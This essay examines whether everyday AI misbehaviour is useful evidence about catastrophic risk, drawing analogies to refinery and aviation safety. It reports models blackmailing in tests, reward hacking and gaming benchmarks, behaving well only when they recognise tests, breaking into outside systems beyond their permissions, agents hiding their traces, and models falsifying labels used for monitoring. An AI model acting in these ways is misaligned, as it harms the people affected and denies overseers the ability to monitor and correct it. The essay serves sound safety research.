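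If a factory buys better gloves, fewer cut fingers don't show that its pressure vessels are safer. An AI developer has the same problem when it trains a model on situations like those in its tests. The developer is arguably worse off, because the factory's count of cut fingers is still accurate, whereas the model may behave well only in situations that resemble the test. This seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on temptations similar to those in a blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

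Domingues and colleagues cite research by Dubiński and others in which some common fixes for emergent misalignment merely hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when something in the context triggered the misalignment.

The second premise is therefore false for some fixes, but the advice training shows that it can be true for others. In those conversations, a user with an ethical problem asked the AI what to do, and the AI explained its reasoning. The AI had no tools and faced no temptation, but training on the conversations improved its behaviour as an agent, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The explanations seem to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per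 cent.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Such different material would probably not have helped unless the misbehaviours had something in common. This resembles the one case in which Bird's promise would hold, where better supervision reduces every hazard at a plant.

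The researchers don't claim to have measured catastrophic risk. They write that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, and that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions in untested situations. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### What a good record shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"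 and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Wider access might have made the reviewers more or less confident. But the examples Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

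If the reviewers are right, a good record is weak evidence of what will happen when capabilities grow. A depot that stores ten litres of petrol can't have an explosion like the one at Buncefield, however badly it maintains its gauges, so its clean record would be a poor reason to expect it to be safe after it installs a six-million-litre tank.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from automated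 R&D was low for the models of mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Estimated risk can rise even as models do better on tests, as happened at Anthropic. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Yet the newer Claude models did better than Claude 4 on tests such as the blackmail dilemma. Both can be true because the risk depends on what a model could do as well as on how often it misbehaves.

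Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses harm from known misalignment separately from the chance of severe misalignment that nobody has found. Everyday failures are good evidence about the known kind. For the unknown kind, the company relies partly on its experience with earlier models, much as a plant manager might point to years without an explosion. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

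A low rate of misbehaviour can also come from a poor test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. Even without gaming, a short test can miss misalignment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on flawed mathematics and gave them the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The average rate of misaligned answers was zero, but on a benchmark with 3,202 items, the same models showed a shift of 0.31 in deception.

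### Will more capable systems fail in new ways?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) predicts new dynamics in AI systems far more capable than people. Developers can test and correct an AI that is too weak to take control from humans. But the first one strong enough to do so will have opportunities that no earlier system had, and if the developers' methods fail then, nobody will get a second attempt. On this view, a good record among weaker systems offers almost no reassurance. Everyday failures can still be bad news, because they show that developers can't yet control precisely what a model learns to pursue.

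Evidence from present systems probably couldn't refute this argument, which is a weakness in a forecast but doesn't make it false. The argument mainly assumes that the change will be so large that methods that worked before will fail.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who treat AI as a normal technology, expect more continuity. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they note that rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They think developers will gain more from extra work on control, meaning measures that limit what agents can do, than on alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. As in process safety, where a relief valve protects a tower whatever caused the pressure to rise, control doesn't depend on whether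 small and large failures share causes.

They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as hacking.

The 2026 incidents fit their prediction that warnings will come before disasters. But people found these agents partly because the agents hid badly. If later agents hide better, the number of known incidents could fall while the true number rises.

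Gradual progress also gives a useful warning only to people who know where the danger begins, and nobody knows where it begins for AI. Petrol vapour, for example, won't burn in air below a concentration of about 1.4 per cent. Someone who knows that limit would see readings of 0.5, 0.8 and then 1.1 per cent as a clear warning, but someone who doesn't may notice only that nothing has caught fire.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a different question, whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

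error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct setting for a valve is 50. A model that always chooses 60 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that chooses 40 half the time and 60 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both models are off by 10 every time, but only the first always errs in the same direction. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

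The researchers measured how incoherent models' errors were in multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

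If so, Heinrich's point about luck applies quite well to AI. An erratic agent that deletes the wrong file might later shut the wrong valve, so studying the first error teaches us something about the second. A model with a consistent hidden goal, however, could do its ordinary work perfectly until it had a chance to act on that goal.

However, a failure can be inconsistent across attempts without being aimless. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, error-incoherence calculated from squared error is one minus the failure rate. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK government's test, so by this measure its failures there were 79 per cent incoherent. Yet in the worst run, the agent took many steps towards a single goal. Any rare failure will score as incoherent, including a determined attempt to seize control. This limits what the measure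 can show about goals, though it doesn't explain why incoherence rose with longer reasoning.

The experiments also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on tasks with clear targets. The researchers worry that where developers specify the training goal badly, errors could become mostly consistent as models grow more capable. Reward hacking suggests that such goals are common.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety science applies to AI despite its novelty. (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy.) They see safety as a property of the whole system, including the people, incentives and procedures around a model, and argue that good test results for the model alone can't establish it. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that one of the plane's subsystems had worked well in a military tanker, but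 the airliner's version had important differences, and fatal crashes followed. Developers who relied on safety training designed for chat to make agents safe made a similar mistake.

The incidents at Anthropic support this view too. All four cases of unauthorized access occurred in tests built by one outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models could reach the internet because the tests were set up incorrectly, and even a fully accurate description of the models would not have revealed that fault.

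But Kroll and colleagues go too far in rejecting questions about risk "from AI". In the UK test, different models behaved differently in the same kind of environment, so the model matters as well as the organization around it. Engineers can study a reactor's design and still accept that operators and managers also cause accidents.

### Where the industrial comparison breaks down

An AI model, unlike a refinery, may notice when it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its risk assessment, since models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. This could greatly weaken the evidence from good behaviour. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. If the model recognized 9,900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to about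 3 per cent.

Industry sometimes has this problem too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Refinery workers can also see when they are being watched. Inspectors therefore make unannounced visits, and AI developers can similarly examine records of ordinary use. Awareness of a test does not always improve behaviour, however. Mythos 5 broke into an outside system while arguing that it was in a simulation. Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and no simple correction will fix both errors.

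A second difference is that a refinery's tanks stay the same size, while each new AI model may be able to do more damage than the last. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but its worst failures do ten times as much harm. If those failures make up the same share of its misbehaviour, the expected harm from them is five times as large, even though the company can truthfully report that misbehaviour has halved.

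Industrial hazards also grow when a company enlarges a plant or puts old equipment to a new use. Engineers are then supposed to reassess the safeguards, and AI developers can do the same by treating each new model as a modified plant. If the change is modest, the record from before it still has some value. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, which is more consistent with gradual progress than with a sudden jump. But a refinery can calculate how much petrol a larger tank will hold before building it, while AI developers usually have to train a model to find out what it can do.

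The third difference is that copies of an AI model share the same faults. Imagine 1,000 plants that each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. They will have one accident a year on average, and more than five in the same year only about once in 1,700 years. Now suppose all of them use the same AI model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of meeting a situation that makes every copy fail. The average is still one accident a year, but now all 1,000 plants have accidents at once in one year out of every 1,000, on average, and there are none in the other years.

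Using a different model as a safeguard may help less than one would hope. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a monitoring model might miss the failures it is meant to catch.

Shared designs cause this problem in industry too. Airlines grounded every 737 MAX after the crashes, and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a warning for other reactors of its type. But a near-miss at one company also reveals a fault at every company that uses the same model, which makes it more valuable as evidence, provided that somebody reports it before the same situation arises elsewhere. The developer may be able to correct the fault everywhere within days, much faster than an aircraft maker can modify a fleet, although it can't force people who have downloaded the model to update their copies.

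### Which of the five claims survives

The common-cause claim holds only in a limited form. The reward hacking experiments show that some everyday misbehaviour has the same origin in training as more serious misbehaviour, and training on advice reduced several kinds of misbehaviour at once. But blackmail by Claude 4 seems to have had a different origin, and nobody knows how much either has in common with a catastrophe.

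The prevention claim holds only for some fixes, and a developer can't tell which ones from the test results that the fix was meant to improve. Separate audits can at least show whether other misbehaviour has fallen too.

The prediction claim has some support among small failures. In the Domingues study, scores on the eight-question test correlated at 0.84 with the overall shift on the larger benchmark. But in 68 per cent of pairs of models with identical scores on the short test, at least one type of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20, and deception accounted for most of the largest differences. Nobody has shown that these scores predict control incidents, let alone catastrophes.

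The ratio claim has no support for AI, since there are no catastrophes to count and the rate of small failures changes with each model. The reassurance claim fails for the reason METR gave. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, their good behaviour can't show that it will stay low, just as BP's injury rate could not show that a refinery was safe from explosions.

The part of the common-cause claim that survives supports Hale's approach of asking which small failures lie on a path to disaster. Anthropic has published cases in which models from several developers falsified labels used for monitoring AI. A false label weakens monitoring, which is one of the safeguards against a misaligned agent, even though it may look no worse in conversation than flattery or an invented reference. A later, more capable model would also have to get past that safeguard.
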